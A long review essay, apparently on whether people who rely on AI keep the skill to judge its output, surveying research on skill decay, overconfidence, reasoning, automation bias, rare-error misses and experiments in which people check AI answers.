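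*Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024) describes an experiment on this kind of bias, in which 150 people learned tasks including two air traffic control simulations and returned for testing a month later. The estimated skill loss depended on how the researchers measured and analysed performance, especially when people were relearning during the test.

### Whether people see it coming

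In an experiment mentioned in the previous section, people predicted about the same recall however far away the test was. It is one of a series in *Predicting One's Own Forgetting* (Koriat, Bjork and colleagues, 2004). In the first experiment, 60 students studied 60 pairs of words for four seconds each. After each pair, they estimated the chance that they would remember the second word when they saw the first. One group expected the test immediately, another the next day and another in a week. The two groups that had to wait saw a reminder of the delay with every question.

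| Time of test | Average prediction | Actual recall |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 52% | 53% |
| Next day | 50% | 29% |
| A week later | 54% | 18% |

The students who took the test immediately were almost perfectly calibrated, while those who waited a week were overconfident by 36 percentage points. But all three groups were about equally good at telling which pairs they were more likely to remember. If the same is true of skills, Tom could know which parts of programming he is weakest at and still overrate himself at all of them.

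Koriat and colleagues described the experiment to 22 other students and asked each to estimate average recall after ten minutes, a day and a week. Their estimates came close to the real results, so the first students had not simply failed to learn that people forget. But when each person estimated recall for only one delay, the length of the delay again had no effect on the estimates. In the most extreme version, separate groups of students estimated that people would recall 35% of the pairs immediately, 40% after a week and 37% after a year.

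Koriat and colleagues then tried to make people think harder about the delay. They asked some to imagine taking the test a week later and offered others money for an accurate estimate, but neither worked. Asking people how much they would forget, instead of how much they would remember, did help. Estimates of forgetting rose from 53% after ten minutes to 67% after a week and 81% after a year. The one-week estimate was still too hopeful, since it implies that people would remember 33%, while the students in the first experiment had remembered 18%.

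Koriat and colleagues conclude that people apply their belief that memory fades only when something brings the idea of change to mind, such as a comparison between two delays or the word "forget". People rarely encounter such prompts in ordinary life. When a programmer starts using an AI, for example, nobody asks them to compare how well they will write tests next month and in five years.

*A Stability Bias in Human Memory* (Kornell and Bjork, 2009) reports that people also underestimate how much they will learn from further study. In 12 experiments, people were told they would study a list of word pairs between one and four times, and predicted how they would do on the final test. They expected little or no benefit from the extra study, although it helped them a great deal. When asked directly, they said that studying does lead to learning. Kornell and Bjork use the term "stability bias"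 for the general tendency to assume that one's memory will stay roughly as it is now. *The Ease of Processing Heuristic and the Stability Bias* (Kornell, Rhodes and colleagues, 2011) describes the findings on learning and forgetting as parallel effects. Together they would discourage practice, because people who expect to forget little and gain little have little reason to practice.

All of this evidence comes from studies of memory for lists of word pairs, which some participants had just studied and others knew only from a description of the task. It can't show how often professionals leave forgetting out of their predictions, since they may have learned from experience that unused skills fade.

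### Noticing a loss that has already happened

People who fail to foresee a loss may still notice it later. Kornell and Bjork write that Koriat's participants would surely have taken more account of the delay if they had judged their memory after the day, week or year had passed. Kornell and Bjork did not test this, but it is reasonable, since people can notice when they try to remember something and fail.

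Some doctors suspect that their skills have faded after time away from their usual work. Tatel cites a study of trainee doctors who had returned to clinical work after a period of research. Both they and their supervisors felt that their surgical skills had declined. In another study, military physicians returning from deployment lacked confidence in carrying out routine and acute procedures, especially those they had seldom performed while away. The correlation between how often they had encountered a procedure and how confident they felt was 0.64. However, a report of low confidence doesn't show how accurate a doctor's suspicion was.

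The doctors also knew that they had been away. Someone who keeps doing the same job with an AI has no return date to make them wonder whether their skills have faded. Macnamara and colleagues drew this contrast between giving up an activity and continuing it with help.

The way people use their past results could make this worse. Kornell and Bjork describe experiments in which people study and take tests on the same material several times. After the first test, people seem to predict that they will do about as well as they did last time. If Tom does the same, his prediction will depend on which performance he has in mind. He might think of the last time he wrote tests alone, ten years ago, or of last week's work with the AI, but neither would tell him what he can do alone today.

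### Judging is almost absent from these studies

Very little of this research measures evaluation skill. Tatel counted a skill only if it produced an action with a physical, non-verbal component, such as typing or inserting a breathing tube. Reciting the steps of a procedure or picking the right answer in a multiple-choice test did not qualify. The monthly rates therefore come from people performing tasks, and don't directly measure whether they could still tell when someone else had performed them badly.

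Arthur and colleagues included mental tasks but did not set out to cover perceptual skills, by which they mean telling things apart and classifying them by perception. A radiologist uses such skills to distinguish two similar abnormalities. Arthur and colleagues suggested a separate review to find out whether these skills fade at a different rate.

Their closest evidence on judging compares recall tests, in which people have to produce the answer, with recognition tests, in which they have to pick it out. The average loss was 0.96 on recall tests and 0.85 on recognition tests, of which there were only 19. If people could still recognise a right answer long after they could no longer produce it, the difference ought to be larger. But recognising something one has studied is much easier than finding a fault in unfamiliar reasoning. Juan had never seen the AI's assertion before, so he could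 not have picked it out of a list as the wrong one.

The studies also mostly concern people who had stopped using a skill completely, which resembles Tom's ten years of gardening more than ten years of work with an AI. Tatel found some results for people who occasionally had the chance to perform the task during the gap, often because the researchers tested them more than once. These people's accuracy declined more slowly, by about 0.06 standard deviations a month, though their speed showed no clear benefit. This is encouraging for refresher practice, but they were performing the task themselves, while someone who reviews an AI's work may use only part of the skill.

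It is hard to say in advance whether that partial use slows the loss or adds to it. Reading the AI's code could act as rehearsal and keep Tom's knowledge accessible. But an older theory, which Tatel traces to reviews by Adams and Farr, holds that people lose access to a skill partly because newly learned skills interfere with it. A programmer who works with an AI may learn to skim, which could interfere with careful testing in a way that nothing a gardener learns would.

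## Whether people can judge what they cannot do

Retention studies don't show whether Tom, who stopped writing tests years ago, could still find the fault in a test that someone else wrote. If he could, he would lose little by letting the AI write the tests. Two lines of research on this question seem at first to disagree. Psychologists who study self-assessment argue that people need the same knowledge to recognise a good answer as to produce one, but those who study argument have found that people judge other people's reasoning better than their own.

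### One body of knowledge for both jobs

The first view, from Kruger and Dunning's *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), is that people who lack the knowledge to do something well carry a "dual burden", because they make mistakes and can't see them. For example, the knowledge that lets someone write a grammatical sentence also lets them notice an ungrammatical one, whoever wrote it. Because people give the answer that seems best to them, those who can't see their mistakes will assume they did well.

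Kruger and Dunning tested students on humour, logic and grammar. In the first of four studies, they asked 65 students to rate how funny 30 jokes were and compared the ratings with those of professional comedians. Students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 58th. On a logic test, the bottom quarter scored at about the 12th percentile but placed themselves at the 68th.

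The third study is the closest to reviewing an AI's work, because students judged other people's answers. They took a grammar test, and some weeks later the researchers invited back the top and bottom quarters and had each person grade five other students' tests. The strong students' grades had an average correlation of 0.66 with the true scores, compared with 0.37 for the weak students, who could still tell good work from bad to some extent.

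Both groups then rated themselves again. The weak students did not lower their ratings, even though they had just read several people's answers, many of them better than their own. The strong students raised theirs, apparently because they saw that other people had found the test harder.

In the fourth study, students solved ten logic problems, estimated how many they had got right, and then either had a short lesson in logic or did an unrelated task. Afterwards they looked at their answers again. In the bottom quarter, those who had the lesson cut their average estimate from 5.3 correct answers to 1.0, much nearer the truth. Those who had no lesson stayed overconfident. The answers had not changed, so the lesson had affected only how well the students could judge them.

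This is good evidence that learning to do a task also teaches people to judge it. It applies more to Ines, who never learned to write tests without an AI, than to Tom. Kruger and Dunning compared people who knew more with people who knew less, and none of their studies followed people who had learned a skill and then lost it. Tom may no longer be able to write a good test from scratch, but reading a faulty one might remind him of what he knew.

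### What the statistical objections leave standing

Critics have attacked the self-ratings in these studies for more than twenty years. If every student in a class guessed that they were at the 60th percentile, the bottom quarter, averaging about the 12th percentile, would overestimate themselves by 48 points, and the top quarter, averaging about the 88th, would underestimate themselves by 28. No student would have more insight than any other, yet the result would look much like that of the joke study, where the bottom quarter overestimated themselves by 46 points.

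The imaginary class combines two effects. People are unsure how well they did, so their guesses cluster near the middle, which is too high for weak performers and too low for strong ones. This is a form of regression to the mean. Most people also rate themselves a little above average, which psychologists call the better-than-average effect. Luck adds to the pattern, because the bottom quarter on any test includes some people who had a bad day and are partly right to rate themselves above their score.

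Kruger and Dunning expected the objection about regression. They replied that regression alone would make the top quarter underestimate themselves as much as the bottom quarter overestimated themselves, but the top quarter's error was smaller. However, the better-than-average effect can produce that difference, as it does in the imaginary class. Correcting for luck does not entirely remove the pattern. Economists asked students to predict an exam result four weeks ahead, then used first-year grades to separate ability from luck in the exam. The weakest students were still vastly overconfident.

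In 2021, Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths, in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, tried to separate the remaining explanations with a mathematical model. In the model, a person starts with a belief about their own ability and revises it according to how many answers they think they got right. They may be wrong about any given answer, with probability ε. The chance that they believe an answer is right is therefore

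P(believes it is right) = (1 − ε) × P(it is right) + ε × P(it is wrong)

Suppose a weak student gets 20% of answers right and a strong student gets 80%, and each has a chance ε of misjudging whether an answer is right. If ε is 0.1, they will believe they got 26% and 74% right. If ε is 0.4, the figures are 44% and 56%, and at 0.5 both students are guessing and believe they got half right. So if everyone is equally bad at judging their own answers, weak students will overestimate themselves and strong students will underestimate themselves. Kruger and Dunning's theory also requires ε to be higher for weak students than for strong ones.

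Jansen and colleagues gave 20 grammar questions to 3,515 people and 20 logic questions to 3,543. They needed large samples because the two versions of the model differ mainly at very high and very low scores, which few people get. The version in which ε falls as scores rise fitted better on both tests. For logic, ε in the best fit was 0.5 for someone with no correct answers and 0.35 for someone with a perfect score. Because ε also reflects how readily people change their opinion of themselves, these values are not literal error rates. Even so, the gap between weak and strong performers is smaller than the popular idea that incompetent people don't know they are incompetent would suggest.

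*Skill and self-knowledge* (McIntosh, Moore and colleagues, 2022) is the most thorough challenge to the theory. In the study, 151 students and graduates solved 90 visual puzzles by choosing which of two pieces completed a pattern, and rated their confidence after each one. The researchers measured each person's skill on a separate set of 48 puzzles to keep luck from distorting the results.

In a study by McIntosh and colleagues, the less skilled participants overestimated themselves, as in earlier studies. But they were also less confident than the skilled participants, and their metacognitive efficiency (how well people monitor themselves given what they know) was no worse. The researchers conclude that the pattern of overestimation is a statistical artefact. They reject the dual-burden account, which holds that people who lack a skill also lack the insight to recognise that they lack it.

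Yet McIntosh and colleagues also found that weak solvers were worse at telling their own right answers from their wrong ones. Skill at the puzzles (d′) and metacognitive sensitivity (meta-d′) correlated at 0.67. They find this relatively uninteresting as psychology, because sensitivity normally falls along with skill. But it is the result that matters for a person who has to accept or reject an AI's answer, because the same number of errors will get through whether psychologists call the cause poor metacognition or poor knowledge.

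The two teams therefore agree that weak performers are worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, but disagree about whether this makes them overrate themselves. This is better for human oversight than the original theory implied, because reviewers who know they lack the skill to judge an answer can ask for help.

McIntosh and colleagues allow for an exception in people who follow a wrong rule and so give wrong answers with high confidence. *Dunning-Kruger Effect* reports that intuitive errors predict overconfidence on a test that includes the bat-and-ball problem, where the wrong answer comes to mind first. Juan's faulty assertion can lead to the same kind of mistake. A programmer who thinks that "two different numbers" must mean two unequal values has no reason to feel unsure.

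### Gymnastics judges and student programmers

Most of this evidence concerns people's judgements of their own answers. Researchers can use sport to study judgements of other people's performances, because some judges can do what they are judging and others can't. In one video test, 58 judges rated 31 gymnasts on the balance beam, and the judges who could perform the skill judged it better. But *Gaze behavior of gymnastics judges* (2018) describes a similar test in which 35 judges rated 21 gymnasts on the vault, and being able to perform the skill made no difference. Judges with a higher licence did better than those with a lower one.

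With so few judges and two different skills, it is hard to say which result is more typical. Nobody assigned judges at random to learn the beam, so those who could perform on it may also have watched more gymnastics. The effect of the licence suggests that people can learn to judge a skill separately from learning to perform it. But gymnastics judges work from official guidelines, and Juan has no such list of what can go wrong with an assertion. A judge who is too old to vault may also still remember perfectly well how to do it. These judges often lack a physical ability, whereas the worry about AI is that people will lose knowledge.

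Programming is a closer match. In *Relationships between reading, tracing and writing skills in introductory programming*, Lopez, Whalley and colleagues analysed the exam answers of 38 students after one semester. Some questions required students to trace code (work out what it does line by line), and others to explain its purpose in plain English. Scores on tracing loops and explaining code together accounted for 46% of the variation in code-writing scores. The researchers proposed a hierarchy in which tracing and explaining come before writing. If they were right, a programmer might lose the ability to write code but keep the more basic ability to read it.

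In *Reevaluating the relationship between explaining, tracing, and writing skills in CS1* (2022), Fowler, Smith and colleagues tested the idea on more than 600 students over four exams. They compared a simplified version of the hierarchy with every other way of linking the skills that put writing last. The proposed version ranked 9th out of 151 on one exam and 125th on another, and no version was among the best on more than one exam. All the skills were so strongly correlated that the exams could not show which depended on which.

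Beginners who read code well tend to write it well too, as one would expect if both skills draw on the same knowledge. But these students were learning both skills in the same course, and two skills can improve together without either depending on the other, just as height and vocabulary both increase as children grow. The correlations also don't show what happens when an experienced programmer stops writing code but keeps reading it.

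Experiments could show more. Fowler and colleagues review work by Kumar in which students who practised tracing code then did better at writing it, especially at syntax. That shows that practice at reading code helps with writing it, but the worry about AI is that people who write less code will get worse at reading it. A trial by Shen and Tamkin is closer to that worry, because programmers who had learned a new tool with AI help fell furthest behind on questions about debugging. Explaining a working program is also easier than finding the fault in one that looks correct, so a student who scored well on explanation in an exam might still have missed the error in Juan's assertion.

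### Stricter with other people's arguments

The case that people can still judge work they can no longer do starts with Mercier and Sperber's theory of why people reason. Their argumentative theory holds that reasoning works best in discussion. A speaker can open with a fairly weak argument, because the other person will object and the speaker can then improve it. The listener has to be more careful, since accepting a bad argument means accepting misleading information. The theory therefore predicts that people will be lazy when they produce arguments and careful when they evaluate other people's.

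This is hard to test by comparing people's own arguments with other people's, because the arguments differ in quality. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, used a trick to avoid this problem. They asked 237 people to solve five short logic problems, each with five possible answers, and to write down their reasons. The participants then saw each problem again, with a reminder of their own answer and with an answer and argument that supposedly came from someone else. They could then change their minds.

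For the fourth problem, the researchers swapped the two answers, presenting each person's real answer and argument as someone else's. They told people who had been wrong that they had chosen the right answer, and people who had been right that they had chosen the most common wrong one.

When the researchers later described the trick, 53% of participants said they had noticed it. The analysis covers the other 47%, who had apparently mistaken their own argument for a stranger's. They rejected it 56% of the time, and did so more often when it supported a wrong answer (66%) than a right one (41%). The share of this group with the right answer rose from 41% to 62%.

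The participants may simply have benefited from a second look at the problem. A second experiment, with 174 people, tested this by adding an earlier stage in which participants gave a quick, intuitive answer. They then had to write an argument for that answer and could change the answer.

| People who did not notice the trick (second experiment) | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ |
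|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an argument for their own quick answer | 20% | 24% | −0.1 |
| Judging that argument as someone else's | 69% | 43% | 0.7 |

The d′ values are calculated from the percentages, with a wrong answer as the signal. People showed no ability to tell right answers from wrong ones while writing their own arguments, but showed some ability a few minutes later, when they thought the same arguments were someone else's. This is the clearest evidence that people can judge reasoning better than they produce it. But they still accepted about three in ten of the bad arguments and rejected more than four in ten of the good ones.

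Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* points out that people who noticed the trick tended to be better at the logic problems, so those left in the analysis may just not have been paying attention. That could explain why they failed to recognise their own words, but not why they rejected more bad arguments than good ones. Trouche and colleagues also found a similar preference on most of the problems they had not tampered with, including among people who noticed the trick.

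A more serious difficulty in applying the result to AI is that the participants had a lot of help. They had already worked on the problem, and they believed they held the opposite answer. Those who rejected a bad argument did so by sticking to the answer the researchers had attributed to them, which was the right one. But people often turn to an AI because they have no answer of their own. Trouche and colleagues also review older experiments in which people who agreed with a conclusion accepted most arguments for it and were not much more likely to reject invalid ones than valid ones.

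It is unclear whether people would be as strict with a machine as with a stranger. Mercier and Sperber (2019) expect a speaker's status to affect how much effort people put into understanding an argument, but not the verdict they reach for a given amount of effort. In an experiment they report, people received equally strong arguments from highly trusted or highly distrusted sources, and the source did not seem to affect their evaluations. If the same is true of AI, trusting the system would harm readers mainly by leading them not to read closely, as happened to Ruth.

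Mercier and Sperber give the example of a mathematical proof, which convinces "a competent audience" just as well when a scoundrel presents it. They concede much of what Kruger and Dunning claim by specifying a competent audience, since a proof can't convince people on its merits if they can't follow it. The two theories are compatible because Kruger and Dunning compare people who know more with people who know less, while Trouche and colleagues compare the same people in two roles. Moving from author to critic can make people use what they know more carefully, but it doesn't give them knowledge they lack.

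### A short argument and a long one

How much this matters for AI depends on what the reader has to check. Two invented examples show the difference.

People may be able to judge some reasoning better than they can produce it. Suppose a resident wants to know whether her parking permit was issued before June, when the price went up. The AI reasons that all permits issued before June expire in December, and hers expires in December, so hers must have been issued before June. The conclusion doesn't follow, because later permits might expire in December too. She can see this without special training by imagining a permit issued in July that also expires in December, though she might have made the same mistake working alone.

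She is most likely to catch the error if she disagrees with the answer. If she remembers queueing for the permit in August, she will look for the gap in the argument and probably find it. If she has forgotten the date and the answer saves her money, she may let it pass.

Suppose a hospital trustee, an accountant by training, asks an AI whether a heart drug prolongs life. The AI's twenty-step analysis compares patients who took the drug for at least a year with patients who took it for less time, adjusts for age and smoking, and finds that the first group lived longer. All the figures are correct. But a patient who dies in the third month can't take a drug for a year, so every patient who died early is in the second group, and the drug would look effective even if it did nothing.

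The trustee can check the arithmetic, but she will find nothing wrong. To find the fault, she has to ask how patients came to be in each group. People learn to ask this by designing such comparisons or studying ones that went wrong. Being strict with the AI will not help her much if she checks the wrong things.

Longer arguments are harder to judge, even for a reader who knows the field. Suppose a reader catches 80% of faulty steps and wrongly objects to 5% of sound ones. Their d′ for single steps is about 2.5. If they reject any argument that contains a step they object to, they will reject 92% of twenty-step arguments with one faulty step, but also 64% of those with none. Their d′ for whole arguments is therefore only about 1.1. If the field is new to them and they catch only 40% of faulty steps, their d′ for whole arguments falls to about 0.4.

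This calculation assumes that the reader judges each step separately and can't investigate the doubtful ones. An expert can investigate a doubtful step by redoing it or trying it on a simple case, and so can discard most of the false alarms. These checks require production skill, which the trustee lacks.

But she would understand the problem with the drug analysis as soon as someone asked about the patients who died in the first few months. She can weigh that objection, though she was unlikely to think of it herself. In the experiments by Trouche and colleagues, the researchers gave people a rival answer, so they never had to search for one. An AI's answer usually comes without a rival, so the reader has to think of the objections. Tom is better placed to do this than the trustee, since he once knew to try a list with repeated numbers. If he no longer thinks of it unprompted, a colleague's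 question about duplicates may be enough to remind him.

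## Experiments on catching a machine's mistakes

A person can know enough to find an error and still miss it, as Ruth did with Juan's assertion. Researchers study such failures by showing people a machine's output with some errors in it and counting how many they catch. They don't measure people's skill before and after a period of relying on the machine, so the experiments can show that people fail to use their knowledge when judging an output, but not that they lose it over time.

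People were failing to catch machines' mistakes before chatbots existed. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed research on two forms of this problem. Automation complacency is poor monitoring of a machine while doing other tasks. Automation bias is a tendency to go along with a machine's advice, which leads people to follow wrong advice and to miss problems the machine didn't flag. Both occur in experts as well as beginners. Practice alone did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey explain both largely by where people direct their attention.

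### Why rare mistakes slip through

People tend to miss things that rarely appear, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 with people searching pictures for a target. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in at most one picture in ten. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites similar findings for airport screeners and drivers.

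Over nine months, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists at a hospital. Only about 1% of all the mammograms in that period showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Later, six of them read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

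The radiologists had the skill to find most of these cancers. In the clinic they seem to have set a higher threshold for raising an alarm, since they also flagged fewer healthy cases (20%, compared with 27% in the session), although that difference could be due to chance. The percentages give a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the session, so they may also have been a little worse at telling cancers from healthy cases in the clinic. The clinic and the session also differed in other ways, which Evans and colleagues could not avoid because radiologists would notice at once if half their patients had cancer.

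Attention probably matters as well. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time. They attribute most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering.

People are more likely to miss a kind of target when that kind is rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Someone who often catches an AI inventing references could still miss a kind of error that it makes once a year.

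A high threshold can be sensible. Suppose the careful judge from the first section, with a d′ of 1.68, wants to give as many correct verdicts as possible. If the AI is wrong 20 times in 100, the judge catches about 51% of its wrong answers at the best threshold. If the AI is wrong 2 times in 100, the judge catches only 7% at the best threshold, because nearly every extra alarm would be false. The number of missed errors in 1,000 answers still falls from about 99 to 19, so people are better off with the more accurate AI, but the judge now removes only one or two errors in 1,000 answers.

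A judge who thinks a missed error is much worse than a false alarm should flag more answers, but checking takes time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives an example in which a full check of a financial draft takes 27 minutes and a missed error loses 10 hours. Checking everything is then worthwhile only if the error rate is above 27 ÷ 600, or 4.5%. The paper tested an AI reviewer instead of people. When the reviewer believed the error rate was 3%, although it was really 30%, it looked up 7.2 fewer lines per draft than it did with the true rate, and it let errors through in 22.5% of drafts instead of none. People may behave differently, but the result shows that a false belief about the error rate can cause misses without any boredom or fatigue.

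The errors that remain may also be harder to see. Developers train many AI systems on human feedback, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that this feedback can't correct mistakes that people don't notice. As training removes the obvious mistakes, a larger share of those left will be ones that reviewers miss.

Paying people to stay alert might help, but *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI gets more accurate. *Flow-by-Flow* also warns that if AI triples the number of applications to an agency and better screening halves the error rate, the agency will approve 50% more harmful applications than before.

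A majority vote among reviewers does not always solve the problem either. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), combining several people's judgements reduced misses in most conditions, but not in one where targets were rare and individuals already missed more than half of them. If three reviewers work independently and the majority decides, the majority misses 35% of errors when each reviewer misses 40%, but 57% when each misses 55%. An organisation could investigate whenever even one reviewer objects, but it would then have more false alarms to deal with.

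### Similar averages, fewer corrections

Most of this research used pictures. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. Many of the questions were similar to the work of overseeing an AI, such as judging whether an AI in a transcript was being deceptive or whether a robot's plan was unsafe. Others tested reasoning or factual knowledge.

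Three people answered each question in each of three conditions, and their most common answer counted as the group's. In the first condition, they worked without AI help. In the second, Anthropic's Sonnet suggested up to three answers with a short reason for each. The answers appeared in random order, and people could not see how confident the model was. In the third, Google's Gemini split the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was most confident about. People could edit these answers and had to answer the rest themselves.

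The groups' overall accuracy changed little with help. They got 62.5% of the questions right alone, 61.7% with Sonnet's help and 64.5% with Gemini's. Shi and colleagues also had each model answer the questions by itself, and found that its help lowered the groups' accuracy on the questions it got wrong and raised it on those it got right. On the questions Sonnet got wrong, the groups' accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with it. On those Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On the questions the models got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 points with Sonnet's help and 11.5 points with Gemini's.

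These effects almost cancel out because the models were right nearly twice as often as they were wrong. Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the questions and wrong on 34.7%, so the change in overall accuracy is

0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1 = 4.8 − 5.6 = −0.8 points

which is the fall from 62.5% to 61.7%. Gemini was right on 63.4% of the questions, so the same calculation gives 0.634 × 11.5 − 0.366 × 14.4, a gain of 2 points. The table shows what this means for every 100 questions.

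| Condition | Group right, model right | Group right, model wrong | All correct group answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone (compared with Sonnet) | 49.8 | 12.7 | 62.5 |
| With Sonnet's help | 54.6 | 7.1 | 61.7 |
| Alone (compared with Gemini) | 49.2 | 13.2 | 62.5 |
| With Gemini's help | 56.5 | 8.0 | 64.5 |

The third row is 0.1 short of its total because of rounding. The middle column of numbers, which shows the mistakes that people could have corrected, matters most to anyone who employs people to check an AI. The groups had 7 or 8 such mistakes per 100 questions with help and about 13 without it.

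The groups also lost accuracy on questions about danger. They judged 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans correctly when working alone, 81.2% with help from Sonnet and 84.9% with help from Gemini. Their accuracy on safe plans went up.

Shi and colleagues call all these comparisons observational. They ran the three conditions as separate studies on a recruitment website, and they can't establish from their records that they assigned people at random. The people who got help did better on the questions the models got right, which would be unexpected if they were simply less able. But they might have been more inclined to copy the models' answers. Also, on two sets of factual questions, the models that answered alone could search the web and the models that gave help could not, so people may have received wrong advice on questions that the table counts as "model right". On one of these sets, Sonnet's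 help lowered accuracy by 26.3 points.

When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another answer on its list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time in a test of lie detection, and 16% of the time in a test of which reply a person had preferred. Choosing at random from three answers would have done better. People didn't know which answer Sonnet preferred, so they weren't deferring to its ranking. Perhaps Sonnet gave a more persuasive reason for its preferred answer, or people found the same wrong answer tempting.

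Gemini's method was meant to leave the uncertain parts to people, but on questions about different cultures, it filled in 96% of the smaller answers and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions. People mostly reviewed answers instead of working them out.

Real reviewers may have a harder job because the errors they look for may be rarer. Shi and colleagues chose questions on which models did fairly badly, and rejected some tests because a model scored about 96%. The models they used were wrong about a third of the time, so the study can't show how much worse people would do if errors were rare.

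### The same mark from a colleague or an AI

Many people in that study would have struggled with the questions anyway. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 teachers in Greece almost everything they needed to mark a piece of work correctly: a student's exercise with five answers, and a list showing which answers were correct. The researchers suggested a mark of 5 out of 10 and asked what mark the work deserved. Some teachers saw work with four correct answers, which deserved 8, and others saw work with one correct answer, which deserved 2. The researchers decided at random whether to say that the suggested mark came from a colleague or from an AI.

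When the suggested mark was too harsh, the teachers' own marks missed the fair mark by an average of 1.4 points if they thought a colleague had suggested it, and 1.6 points if they thought an AI had. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the teachers, the AI label added 0.3 points to the error, or 22%. When the suggested mark was too generous, there was no clear difference: the average error was 1.9 points with a colleague's label and 1.8 with an AI's. The estimate for generous marks is imprecise, but a combined analysis also found that the AI label's effect differed between harsh and generous suggested marks.

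This is a nearly pure case of Ruth's failure, because any of these teachers could count the correct answers and no skill had time to fade during a short survey. However, most of the error also appeared when teachers thought the mark came from a colleague. People often adjust too little from a suggested number, and the AI label made this somewhat worse. Some teachers may also have given a low mark for their own reasons, such as thinking that the one mistake was serious. Since every teacher saw a suggested mark, the experiment can't show what they would have given without one.

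Megalokonomou offers an explanation in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*: "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." The evidence for this explanation is weaker than for the effect itself. The researchers asked teachers about the grader's ability only after the teachers had given their marks. In their analysis, perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the effect of the AI label on harsh marks. But they also report that teachers rated human graders as more able than AI graders in both situations, which is hard to reconcile with teachers deferring to the AI because it seemed more competent.

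The AI label had a clear effect on harsh marks among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. It had little or no clear effect in the comparison groups. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these comparisons because some estimates overlap. Still, confidence with technology did not appear to protect teachers from the label's effect. The stakes were low, with a €0.50 donation to charity for each completed survey. Teachers might take more care over their own students' work, or less at the end of a long evening of marking.

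### Looking up an answer already seen

The teachers could correct the mark from a list, but people who lack the knowledge to judge an answer have to look for evidence, and seeing the AI's answer first may affect how they interpret that evidence. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and people first estimated the chance that each was right. They then saw an answer from GPT-4, a model from 2023, with a warning that it was right most of the time but not always. After revising their estimate, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate.

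GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. After doing their research, people were right on 73% or 74%, depending on whether they had also received AI-written suggestions about what to look up. They would have done about as well by accepting every answer. On the questions GPT-4 got wrong, research raised their confidence in its answer on average, though by less than on the questions it got right. One person who had found nothing against a wrong answer wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

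It is reasonable to trust an answer a little more after searching hard for an objection and finding none. But across many wrong answers, good research should turn up enough objections to lower confidence on average. Confidence rose instead, so people must have found misleading evidence or read too much into what they found. Recchia and colleagues blame confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. This explanation is uncertain for two reasons. GPT-4 was wrong on only 12 questions, and these may have been ones on which easily found sources mislead everybody. Everyone also saw GPT-4's answer before doing the research, so there was no comparison group that did the same research without seeing it.

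The suggestions about what to look up didn't help overall. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts later judged that only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Like the trustee with the heart drug, the freelancers didn't know which questions to ask.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a well-known 2022 experiment in which Bowman and colleagues found that people talking to an AI answered questions better than either people or the AI alone. On a test of factual knowledge, conversations that ended in a right answer were shorter on average than those that ended in a wrong one, and people did best when they never consulted the AI. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the AI's answer to the rest, which could improve their scores even if they didn't check the AI's answers.

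This strategy can produce high scores. Suppose someone knows the answers to 30% of the questions, and the AI is right on 70% of them, whether or not the person knows the answer. Together they will get 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.70, or 79%, right. They beat the AI by 9 points even though the person has never examined its reasoning. If the AI improves to 98%, the same strategy gives 98.6%, and the person's contribution almost disappears. It disappears first on the questions the person can't answer, where a check would be most useful.

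### When people do object

People don't always defer to the machine. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had 12 people with teaching experience score 12 educational videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities before seeing an AI's scores and reasons. The researchers told these experts that the AI could be wrong and that they should verify its scores, but not that some of the scores contained planted errors of at least two points. The experts then rated how far they agreed with each AI score. For a randomly chosen pair of one planted error and one sound score, they would agree less with the error about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This corresponds to a d′ of about 1.0.

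The average error in the experts' own scores also fell, from 0.87 points to 0.73. However, the researcher who set the correct scores had read the AI's comments, which may have made the AI's influence look more helpful than it was. The planted errors were also large, and the researchers kept only those that people could verify from the video.

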